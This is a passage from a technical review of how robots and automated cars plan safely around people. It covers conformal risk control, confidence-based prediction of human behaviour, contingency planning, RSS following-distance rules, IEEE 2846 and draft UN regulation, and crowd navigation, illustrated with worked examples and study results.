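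n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ target

Here n is the number of calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the new case having loss B.

Suppose that, for the delivery robot, a collision counts as 1,000 seconds of delay and the target is an expected loss of 3 seconds. With 999 recorded encounters, the second term is 1 second, and each collision adds 1 second to the left-hand side. The designer can therefore use the least cautious setting that would have caused no more than two collisions. With fewer than 333 encounters, the second term alone exceeds 3 seconds, and the procedure falls back on the most cautious setting.

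One of the assumptions, stated in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), is that a more conservative action never increases the loss. Enlarging a prediction region meets this condition because it can't cause more misses, but braking hard can violate it if the robot gets hit from behind. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They restore the guarantee by assigning each setting the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is useful only if caution rarely increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that risk control can still work without the assumption if there are enough calibration cases for the number of settings considered.

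### A test in simulated crowds

In March 2026, *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* applied the idea to a robot passing people. A safety filter scores each possible robot movement by how well it keeps the robot at least one metre from people, and changes the planned movement as little as possible while keeping the score above zero. The score depends on the person's next action, which the filter has to predict. The study used risk control to choose a safety margin to subtract from the score, and defined the loss as the amount by which the prediction error exceeds the margin.

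Successive moments in an encounter are not exchangeable, so the calibration gave more weight to later ones, following *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023). This adds a hard-to-compute error term to the guarantee. A small neural network then learned to estimate the right margin from the current situation.

The study ran 100 head-on encounters, in which a simulated person passed at random on the left or right, and 500 runs in crowds whose movements came from a diffusion model trained on recorded pedestrians. The table gives results as percentages of runs. A violation means breaking the safety constraint, with or without a collision.

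| | Head-on: collision | Head-on: violation | Head-on: goal reached | Crowd: collision | Crowd: violation | Crowd: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16 | 57 | 100 | 38.8 | 81.4 | 96.4 |
| Fixed margin | 0 | 1 | 14 | 10.2 | 49.0 | 31.6 |
| Adapting margin | 2 | 15 | 78 | 3.0 | 53.2 | 84.8 |

Compared with no margin, the adapting margin prevented about three collisions in crowds for every additional run in which the robot failed to reach its goal. In head-on encounters, it caused about three such failures for every two collisions it prevented, so it was worthwhile there only if a collision is at least 1.6 times as bad as a failure. With the fixed margin, the robot failed to reach its goal in most runs, and in crowds it also collided more often than with the adapting margin.

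The safety guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The study aimed for 99 percent safety at each time step and limited the average excess error to 0.01. But the average is also 0.01 if the error exceeds the margin by 1 in one step out of 100. For 99 percent safety, the study's theorem therefore requires an additional margin of at least 1, which the published algorithm doesn't list. (The text pairs its settings with a parameter γ of 0.99, for which the theorem promises only 1 percent.)

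The target also applies to each step separately. If each of the 80 steps in a head-on run has an independent 1 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation during the run is 55 percent. According to the study, the robot missed its 99 percent target because of errors in the network that estimates the margin, and the method will perform worse if people behave differently from the calibration data. No live person took part, and the pedestrian recordings contained no robot.

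### Calibrating decisions

A prediction region can grow because of someone on the far side of a square who doesn't affect the robot's route. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) avoid this by calibrating the robot's decisions directly. Their planner weighs progress towards the goal against distance from people. After each step, it increases the weight on distance if the robot was within two metres of somebody and reduces it otherwise. A wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian therefore doesn't increase that weight unless it leads the robot too close to someone.

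They prove that, whatever people do, the average loss can exceed the chosen target only by an amount that shrinks towards zero over time. The proof requires the planner to have an "eventually safe" setting, which brings the average loss low enough within a fixed number of steps if the robot keeps to it. For prediction regions such a setting always exists, because the region can cover the whole floor. For a robot moving around people, its existence has to be assumed, because someone can walk into the robot even when it is standing still.

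Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot in one video of a busy campus crossing. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided, and a very cautious one never got across. The decision method took between 16 and 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of four step sizes. With adaptive prediction regions, the robot took between 25 and 27 seconds and collided at every step size tried. Some of those collisions happened because the regions left the robot nowhere to go and pedestrians walked into it. The recorded pedestrians couldn't see the robot, so real ones might have walked around it.

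The theorem guarantees an average distance of at least two metres, which a robot could achieve by spending half its time four metres away and the other half in contact. In the collision-free runs, the closest approach was between 1.1 and 1.3 metres, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum distance.

The method learns during operation, so some of its mistakes happen around real people. Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that is calibrated beforehand with conformal risk control. The designer must then work out what the loss in each recorded encounter would have been under every other setting, which is difficult if the person would have reacted differently.

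### When the new plan changes what people do

The same difficulty affects any threshold set from old recordings. Suppose the calibration walks were recorded around a robot that cuts close to people, so that they step aside. With the calibrated threshold, the robot leaves more room and people stop stepping aside, so the recordings no longer describe how they behave. New recordings would change the threshold, and with it people's behaviour, again. Lindemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the robot's movements don't affect people. That is true of Bajcsy's pedestrian, but real pedestrians often do react to the robot.

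Binny and Dixit show in simulation that the resulting error can push the miss rate below or above its target. With two vehicles and a target of 15 percent, a single calibration missed only 0.3 percent of positions, and its needless caution sometimes left the vehicles in deadlock. With three vehicles, all using calibrated regions, the miss rate was 40.4 percent against a target of 10 percent.

They propose recalibrating repeatedly until behaviour settles, spreading the same total number of recordings over several rounds. In the three-vehicle case, this reduced misses to 11.0 percent, and to 7.1 percent when they also retrained the predictor each round. They prove that the process settles if each change in the regions produces a smaller change in the next round's regions. But in the three-vehicle simulation without retraining, the regions began to change again after more rounds. *Distributed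 Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that this approach establishes convergence but not coverage after each update, so people who meet the robot in the early rounds have no coverage guarantee.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round. The robot starts with a radius large enough to be safe and records how people behave around it. The designer finds the radius that would have been sufficient, then adds a margin for how much people might react to the next change of plan. If people's paths can shift by at most m metres for each metre of change in the radius, the new radius must be at least

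measured radius + m × (old radius − new radius)

Solving for the smallest value gives

new radius = (measured radius + m × old radius)/(1 + m)

In their simulation of six drones, the old radius was 8 metres, the measured radius 1.31 metres and m was 0.6. The new radius was therefore 3.82 metres, and after several more rounds it settled at about 1 metre. (Their proof that the radius settles requires m to be below one third, so it doesn't cover this case, although the safety guarantee does.)

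They also simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. The target was 90 percent coverage. With a single calibration, coverage fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated without the margin, coverage was also near zero in the early rounds but then recovered. With the margin, coverage stayed at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. The low coverage is less dangerous than it looks, because this pedestrian leaves the predicted region by moving away from the car.

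*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* extends the margin approach to several agents. For people, the hardest part is finding m. A pedestrian at a kerb may wait for one car but cross in front of another travelling slightly slower, and no modest value of m covers such a sudden switch. The method also needs fresh data for each round, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 1,000 runs per round in the car simulation. Collecting that many encounters with real people after every software change would take a long time.

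### Harms too rare to count

Even perfect recordings of people who never change their behaviour say little about very rare events. Suppose a robot has had n independent encounters, and nobody has yet made a particular harmful deviation. If its true probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the record leaves credible at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

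Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean encounters, the true rate could still be 0.3 percent.

To justify ignoring the deviation from its record alone, this limit has to fall below the break-even probability. For the detour that takes 3 seconds:

| Harm if ignored | Break-even probability | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bump from a light robot, late braking prevents 90 percent of the harm | 3% | 100 |
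| Bump from a light robot, no late braking | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| Serious injury, no late braking | 0.0003% | 1,000,000 |

One deviation in the record raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the second row would then need about 1,600 encounters.

Coverage of 95 percent is far too weak for such decisions. It allows the person to leave the predicted set in 5 percent of encounters, about 17 times the break-even probability in the second row. The coverage figure doesn't show how many of those departures put the person in the robot's way. The shorter route would be justified only if fewer than 6 percent of them did, or fewer than 0.006 percent where the result would be a serious injury.

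The same shortage of data makes a stricter error target hard to meet. Split conformal prediction needs 333 walks for an average coverage of 99.7 percent, and about 1,000 for 95 percent confidence that the true coverage is that high. With conformal risk control, a designer can at least see the shortage, because the robot stays at its most cautious setting until there is enough data. For a worst loss of 1,000,000 seconds and a target of 3 seconds, that takes 333,333 encounters.

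The encounters must also be independent, so a thousand passes by the same twenty office workers don't count as a thousand encounters. If the robot's plan changes in a way that people react to, the count starts again. For severe harms, a designer will therefore usually have to rely on something other than a clean record, such as physical limits on how far a person can move in time, or a lower speed. If halving the speed quadruples the break-even probability, as in the earlier example, it also cuts the number of clean encounters needed for the same detour to a quarter.

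## Can the planner guard against less as it learns about the person?

A threshold set from old recordings describes people in general, but the robot can also watch the person in front of it. After a few seconds, it may have good evidence that this person is walking straight to a doorway, or that the model doesn't explain their movements at all. The planner can then guard against less in the first case and more in the second, provided the evidence arrives while the robot can still act on it.

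### Treating β as confidence in the model

So far the designer has fixed the rationality parameter β in advance. Fisac and colleagues instead let the robot infer it during the encounter. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains the person, which may have little to do with the person's rationality. For example, it is sensible to walk around spilled coffee, but if the robot's map doesn't include the spill, a low β fits the person's path better than a high one.

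The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced logarithmically, and updates it after each observed action u:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | β) × b(β)

To predict the next step, it averages over the values of β, weighting each by its belief.

Two values of β, 10 and 0.05, are enough to show the effect. Fisac and colleagues used both as fixed settings for comparison. Suppose the robot knows that the person is going to A, and the person chooses among the same three headings as before. A and B are now far away in their old directions, so the figures don't change as the person walks. The robot initially assigns β = 10 a probability of 0.5.

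| Step | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 | New belief in β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 0.916 | 0.339 | 0.73 |
| Straight ahead | 0.083 | 0.335 | 0.20 |
| Towards B | 0.0004 | 0.326 | 0.001 |

At the start, the predicted chance that the next step goes towards B is 16 percent. A step towards A lowers it to 9 percent, while a step straight ahead raises it to 26 percent.

Inferring β also helps with the unmodelled chair between the doorways. When β was fixed, the robot's belief stayed at one half for each doorway, and nothing showed that both were wrong. With β in the belief, the probability of β = 10 falls to 0.06 after the person takes two steps straight ahead, because neither doorway explains those steps well. The robot can keep a joint belief over β and the goal or, if that takes too much computation, infer β using only its current best estimate of the goal.

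### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They then replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its destination using either the inferred β or one of the two fixed values.

When people walked straight to a goal that the robot's model included, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the version with the inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. The two versions with a fixed β came closer to the person and took longer to reach the destination. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which the model didn't include as a goal. All three versions kept similar distances, but the one with the inferred β was several seconds faster than the others.

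The robot with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive one, which is surprising because that setting should have made it the most cautious. One possible reason is the probability dilution described earlier. Bajcsy notes that as predictions look further ahead, a smaller share of the positions the person could reach stays above a fixed cutoff. A robot that spreads probability very widely can therefore treat much of the room as free.

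The results support adapting β over fixing it at either of two extremes, but they don't show that adapting it beats a well-chosen fixed value in between. The recorded people also couldn't react to the simulated quadcopter.

The planner can also underestimate the risk of a collision, because it uses the highest collision probability at any one moment as the probability for the whole flight. If there is a 1 percent chance of a collision at each of ten moments, the planner's estimate is 1 percent, but the true total could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to reduce the risk that the estimate leaves out.

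### Guarding against less around a cooperative driver

A pedestrian model that ignores the robot can't explain a driver who slows down to let it merge. Bajcsy's thesis adapts the idea to driving by using a Stackelberg game as the human model. A driver who follows responds to the robot's plan, while one who leads chooses a path expecting the robot to respond. The driver is noisy-rational in both roles, and the robot infers the role together with β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20.

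Here the robot tries to stay out of an *unsafe set*, which is every combination of positions, directions and speeds from which it could not avoid a collision if the other driver took the worst action the planner allows for. Unlike the restricted reachable set, the unsafe set accounts for the robot's own evasive manoeuvres. The robot follows its ordinary plan until it reaches the edge of the unsafe set, when a safety controller takes over.

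Allowing the other driver every physically possible action gives the full unsafe set. To shrink it, the robot generates a list of paths the driver might take and drops those with a probability of 0.001 or less. It finds the highest and lowest acceleration and turning rate among the remaining paths, and looks up the unsafe set for those limits. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the belief moves to β = 0.1, every path becomes about equally probable, and the set grows back towards its full size. (This requires a threshold below one divided by the number of paths. Otherwise equal probabilities would rule out every path.)

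Bajcsy tested this on simulated drivers, with 20 interactions for each row of the table. The override rate measures how often the safety controller was controlling the robot, and the reward combines the robot's driving goals.

| Scenario and driver | Override rate, full set | Override rate, adaptive set | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
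| Roundabout, unmodelled | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway, as modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, unmodelled | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

The unmodelled driver held the controls constant, as a distracted person might. The adaptive set gave the robot almost no advantage with this driver, as intended. None of the 20 runs ended in a collision, but with so few runs the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

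Both the confidence estimate β and the game mattered. When Bajcsy removed β and kept the game, the robot collided with the unmodelled driver in 25 percent of runs. When she kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, about the same as with the full set. The simpler model could not explain yielding, so confidence in it was always low. A confidence estimate can therefore preserve efficiency only if the underlying model explains ordinary behaviour well.

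Bajcsy also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real cars. The adaptive set was much smaller than the full one, and the recorded cars entered it less often, though they still did in some interactions. Even a set based on the range of controls each driver used was more cautious than real drivers were. Because the cars followed fixed paths, this test shows how cautious the sets are but not how people would respond to a robot using them.

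### Updating the set around a learned predictor

Many cars predict traffic with neural networks that have no explicit β. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, add one to Trajectron++, a network that predicts a bell curve over another driver's steering and acceleration. They divide the variance by this β, a confidence value between 0.03 and 1, so the standard deviation can grow to almost six times its original size. They use Bayes' rule to raise β when the network predicted the driver's latest action well and lower it when it didn't.

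Every change in confidence changes the area the other car might reach, and re-solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation each time would be too slow. Nakamura and Bansal therefore include the limits on steering and acceleration as extra dimensions and train DeepReach on the resulting 14-dimensional problem. The trained network checks for a possible collision in about 4 milliseconds.

They tested the method on two recorded scenes that they expected Trajectron++ to predict poorly. In each, a simulated car approached an intersection at 21 metres per second.

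| | Distance to the stop line when the car detected danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn, with confidence | 52.5 m | Stopped safely |
| U-turn, without | 10.5 m | Collided |
| Driver runs a stop sign, with confidence | 47.8 m | Stopped safely |
| Driver runs a stop sign, without | 5.8 m | Collided |

At that speed, even braking at 10 metres per second squared takes 22 metres. The confidence estimate gave the car two more seconds to react, enough to stop by braking at a moderate 4 to 5 metres per second squared. In the break-even rule, this is the difference between an r of nearly 1 and an r of nearly 0.

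Nakamura and Bansal hand-tuned the lowest confidence value on these same two scenes, and they don't report how often the method would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The set also leaves out a lot for a safety measure. At full confidence, it covers only the central 7.5 percent of the predicted distribution for each control, a figure they chose to match the areas that Trajectron++ produces by random sampling. At the lowest confidence, the range still covers only about 41 percent of the original distribution. The car guards against someone who holds the most extreme of these controls for three seconds, so the set includes many paths whose controls sometimes leave the range but average out within it. It excludes a sustained hard swerve.

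### How long does it take to find out?

Bansal and colleagues use reachability to calculate how quickly a robot can learn. Their joint state includes the belief, so they can compute how soon the belief reaches a target. The person may take any action whose density is at least δ under the true hypothesis. The time is shortest when the person chooses the most informative of these actions and longest when they choose the least informative.

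In their example, a person either walks straight, with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees, or walks in random directions. The person is in fact walking straight, but the robot's belief in that hypothesis starts at 0.1 and needs to reach 0.9. This takes 3.2 seconds if the person keeps exactly to the expected heading, and 11.2 seconds if they stay about 15 degrees off it.

The difference comes from how much the planner learns from each observation. The exact heading is about 25 times as probable for somebody walking straight as for a random walker, whose headings have a density of 0.16 per radian. A heading at the threshold used in the example, δ = 0.3, is only 1.9 times as probable. If δ were below 0.16, the person could choose headings that were never evidence for the true hypothesis, and there would be no maximum time. The limit of 11.2 seconds therefore depends on the person staying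 within the plausible set, as does the guarantee for the restricted reachable set.

In the original room with two doorways five metres away, a person who heads directly for A raises the belief in A to 0.96 in two seconds. But with δ = 0.2, a person going to A could plausibly walk straight ahead for the first six seconds, which reveals nothing about the goal. Their seventh step, towards A, would then raise the belief to 0.91.

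Bajcsy applies the same analysis to the confidence estimate. In a simulated bookshop, she computes the shortest time in which a robot could become 90 percent sure that its model doesn't explain a person. If the robot starts with even beliefs, this time ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person stands. A person walking at 0.6 metres per second covers about 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time. Detection takes longest in cramped corners, where the shelves force everyone to make the same moves whatever their goal. It also takes longer if the robot starts out confident in its model. These are the shortest possible times, so a robot should allow for more.

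### Keeping both options open

A planner can use these times to set how long the shared first part of a contingency plan must stay safe for every future before the plan branches. Near the two doorways, a robot could slow down where it can still pass on either side, then choose a side once it has learned where the person is going. Bansal and colleagues propose guarding against both hypotheses until the maximum learning time, and only against the likely one afterwards.

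Bajcsy tested this with a simulated robot car turning left across the path of another car, which might go straight or turn. The robot observed the other car about 11 times a second. One version of the plan branched after 0.33 seconds, a time set by rule of thumb, and another branched at the calculated maximum time to learn. A third guarded against both possibilities throughout. The table gives averages over several starting speeds and both of the other driver's goals.

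| Plan | Robot's starting belief | Distance left to its goal | Closest distance between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against both throughout | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branch at 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branch at 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branch at 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branch at the maximum time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branch at the maximum time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
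| Branch at the maximum time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative distance means the cars overlapped. The early branch came after only three or four observations, so the robot often committed to a path while the other car could still go either way. By then, the robot might have had no safe path left. Waiting for the maximum time kept the average closest distance positive, even when the starting belief was wrong, and in most cases brought the robot closer to its goal than the early branch did. But the closest distances varied by more than their averages, so a positive average doesn't prove that every run was safe.

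*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) avoids choosing a branching time by planning a reaction to the other driver at every time step. Its planner learns from recordings how several cars respond to one another. The robot can also act to learn about the other driver sooner. For a left turn across traffic, the best fixed plan is to wait outside the intersection until the other car has passed. With a contingent plan, the robot edges in, sees whether the other driver yields, and then turns or waits. In a driving simulator, planners without contingencies failed at such tasks. Edging forward is useful only if the robot can still stop safely when the other driver doesn't yield.

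### When ordinary behaviour comes first

All of these methods reduce protection when a person behaves predictably, which is a problem if the person then does something else. In the example with two values of β, suppose the person takes ten steps towards A and then starts walking straight ahead. After those ten steps, the robot assigns a probability of only 0.04 percent to a turn towards B. Its belief in β = 10 falls below one half only after the person has taken eight steps straight ahead. At one step a second, the person has walked 4.8 metres in that time, and a robot approaching at the same speed has also covered 4.8 metres.

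A robot can limit this by letting old evidence fade. Fisac and colleagues move the belief over β slightly back towards an even spread between observations, and Nakamura and Bansal do something similar. If the robot moves the belief 5 percent of the way back before each step, the belief in β = 10 levels off at about 0.985, and three steps straight ahead bring it below one half. But the predicted chance of a turn towards B then never falls below about 1.3 percent during ordinary walking, so a planner with an action threshold of 0.01 would keep guarding against that turn however long the person had walked normally. The fading rate works much like η, the designer's doubt about the model, because it sets a minimum that normal behaviour can't lower.

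Even fast learning may be too slow for a given robot. The time to detect a deviation plus the time to stop must be shorter than the time until a collision. A car travelling at 21 metres per second needs 22 metres to brake hard, plus 21 metres for each second it takes to detect the deviation. When it has less room than that, the robot must guard against the deviation in advance. Adaptive conformal methods have the same limitation because they also react only after a miss.

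People can also delay detection without meaning to. Bajcsy computed the movements that would hide a walker's goal for longest, and the resulting path was a zigzag. In one case, this increased the time the robot needed to identify the goal from about 1 second to 5. Few pedestrians try to deceive a robot, but someone checking door numbers on both sides of a corridor might walk in much the same way.

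### Planning on what the robot will learn

A robot can also rely on what it will learn later. In *Deception Game*, the car checks whether it would notice in time to respond if a person began to do something dangerous. If so, it can proceed without guarding against that action now. The planner sets aside hypotheses whose belief is below a cutoff of 0.2, but its safety calculation accounts for their possible return.

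The study compared this planner with three others in 1,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian or Segway rider crossing a road. The unmodelled person could take actions from hypotheses with a belief as low as 0.05. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road.

| Planner | Time, person as modelled | Failures, person as modelled | Failures, unmodelled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely hypothesis | 4.49 s | 11% | 16.4% |
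| Contingency plan | 5.20 s | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Guards against all hypotheses | 6.27 s | 0% | 0% |
| Counts on future learning | 4.73 s | 0% | 3.3% |

Counting on future learning saves about 1.5 seconds compared with guarding against every hypothesis, and is just as safe as long as people act within the threshold. If a failure is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, the 3.3 percent failure rate equals a loss of 33 seconds for each person who acts outside the threshold. The time saved is then worth the risk only if fewer than about 5 percent of people do so. For a car, the acceptable share would be much smaller because a collision does far more harm.

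In June 2026, Hu reported tests of this approach in an 18-dimensional simulation from earlier work, which has too many dimensions to solve exactly. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents, a neural filter that relied on future learning kept the car safe in 94.3 percent of trials, and the car finished its task in 99.8 percent. With a filter trained the same way but without the belief, the car stayed safe in 77.7 percent of trials and finished its task in 37.6 percent. In the smaller exact problem, guarding against every hypothesis never failed, so errors in the neural approximation probably explain part of this difference.

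Hu also trains a separate network on a million simulated starting situations to predict whether the car's inferences will be reliable. The car uses the filter only if the prediction is favourable, and otherwise hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter if one is available. The network rejects just under 5 percent of situations, which raises the certified safety level, a statistical lower limit on the share of safe encounters, from 97.34 to 99.21 percent. Wrong inferences were still involved in 101 of the 107 remaining failures. The certified level applies only to the simulated opponent, so a designer would need evidence about real people before relying on it.

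## What changes on real roads, where people react to cautious vehicles?

A designer can set δ at any level in a laboratory and see what happens, but on public roads other people bear much of the risk and delay. Carmakers, standards bodies and regulators have therefore tried to agree on which human errors an automated vehicle must allow for. People also react to how cautiously a vehicle drives, which can change how much efficiency it loses by guarding against certain actions and how often people take those actions.

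### How hard might the car ahead brake?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The paper came from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and bases the rules on the legal "duty of care", which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. A car with traffic on every side can't rule out a crash whatever it does, and it can avoid being surrounded only by not driving. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

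It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't force your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive a minimum following distance. They imagine that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The car behind speeds up until it responds, then brakes only moderately. To stop in time, it needs a gap of at least

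gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v and w are the speeds of the car behind and the car ahead, ρ is the response time, and a is the most the car behind might accelerate during it. The car behind then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at B at most. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

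Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². If the car ahead can brake at up to 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 33.3 = 32.0 metres. The table adds two more cautious assumptions and shows how many five-metre cars per hour could use the lane if they all kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking allowed for | Minimum gap | Cars per hour | Loss of flow |
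|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 | – |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 | 18% |
| The car ahead stops dead | 65.4 m | 1,020 | 47% |

B serves much the same purpose as δ in a robot's planner. The car guards against all braking up to B and ignores anything harder, but B is a physical quantity, so the rule needs no probabilities or beliefs about what the other driver wants. Someone still has to choose B, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to do it. They acknowledge that a high B covers more of what drivers really do but makes the car drive extremely defensively.

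A higher B mostly delays people outside the car. A single car that follows at 40 metres instead of 32 arrives 0.4 seconds later. On an empty road that is the only delay, but in a full lane the same margin cuts the lane's capacity by nearly a fifth. An operator that counts only its own passengers' time would therefore choose a larger margin than a road authority would.

The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car ahead fails if the car ahead brakes harder than B. In the example, if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², a car keeping 32 metres behind could hit it at about 8 m/s. But this also requires the following car to accelerate throughout its response time and then brake at only 4 m/s². Braking at 4.7 m/s² would avoid the crash. The formula uses worst-case values for several quantities at once, so it leaves some margin when one of them turns out wrong.

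*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. Such a proof is attractive because road testing takes so long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. By the 3/n rule, showing that with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a fatal accident, or 90 billion miles at their assumed 30 miles per hour. Any change to the planning software would restart the count. The proof avoids this testing, but it doesn't show how often real drivers stay within its assumptions, so data are still needed to measure that.

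### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has tried to settle which assumptions a vehicle must make about other road users. Its *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road. Would a driver expect this person to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or rely on experience to judge what is "reasonably foreseeable"? The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, lists a minimum set of assumptions that developers of safety models must consider.

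A developer still needs values for those assumptions. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose them for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and check them against the safety model's output. According to an IEEE (2026) status report, an amendment approved in May 2026 covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. The votes are therefore held by companies that lose efficiency when vehicles are too cautious, rather than by the people who would be harmed if vehicles were not cautious enough.

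The standard also leaves out much of the problem that the plausible set is meant to solve, because it excludes sources of uncertainty such as errors in prediction and perception. IEEE does not promise that a vehicle meeting the standard will be safe in every scenario. A car could allow for every listed behaviour and still crash because it mistook a person about to cross for one waiting at a bus stop.

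Regulators instead compare the vehicle with a person. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that in January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft requiring automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets nearly the same standard. According to UN News (2026), the UN rules also require manufacturers to have audited safety management, record safety data on board, and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after sale.

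The UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object, and they have until the end of January 2027 to do so.

A careful driver slows down beside a row of parked cars because a child might run out, even though almost none of these rows hides a child. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops two metres short if it was travelling at 8 metres per second, but at 13 it hits the child at more than 10 metres per second. Driving past 50 metres of parked cars at the lower speed takes about 2.4 seconds longer. If a serious injury counts as a million seconds of delay, as in the earlier examples, slowing down is worthwhile if a child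 runs out this close to the car more than about once in 400,000 passes.

Drivers do this without calculating, and the legal standard doesn't require them to calculate. This makes the standard easy to apply to a familiar street but hard to turn into a value of δ. The standard also doesn't specify how a careful driver would act in the car's place when the car reacts faster than a person but is worse at predicting what people are about to do.

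### If nobody is expected to make room

RSS and IEEE 2846 limit how badly the vehicle must expect other people to behave. A planner can also fail by expecting too little cooperation. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a planner in a dense enough crowd finds every way forward unsafe.

Uncertainty can make a robot freeze in a crowd, because the predicted region around each person grows with time until the regions merge and leave no gap. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everybody would walk in its absence. For example, a robot that is half a metre wide and keeps 30 centimetres clear on each side needs a gap of 1.1 metres. If a row of people comes towards it with half a metre between their shoulders, a planner that takes their paths as fixed has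 to go around the whole row. In reality, the two people nearest the robot could each step 30 centimetres aside and let it through.

Guarding against more human actions makes the problem worse. If the robot also allows for each person drifting 20 centimetres either way, the gap it plans for shrinks from 50 centimetres to 10. The restricted reachable set can't solve this by itself, because the pedestrian in Bajcsy's model never reacts to the robot.

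Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate distribution over paths for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that is close to one when everybody keeps apart and lower when any two get near each other. Combinations in which the robot goes forward and two people move aside become probable, and the robot follows its path in the most probable combination.

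Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). Over three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a robot travelled six metres through whoever was there. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. They counted those runs as unsafe.

The planner that ignored cooperation met dense crowds more often than the others, which exaggerates its disadvantage. To correct for this, the last column weights each planner's published results at each density by how often the planner that ignored cooperation faced that density.

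| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at the same mix of densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cooperation | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Models cooperation, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Models cooperation, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

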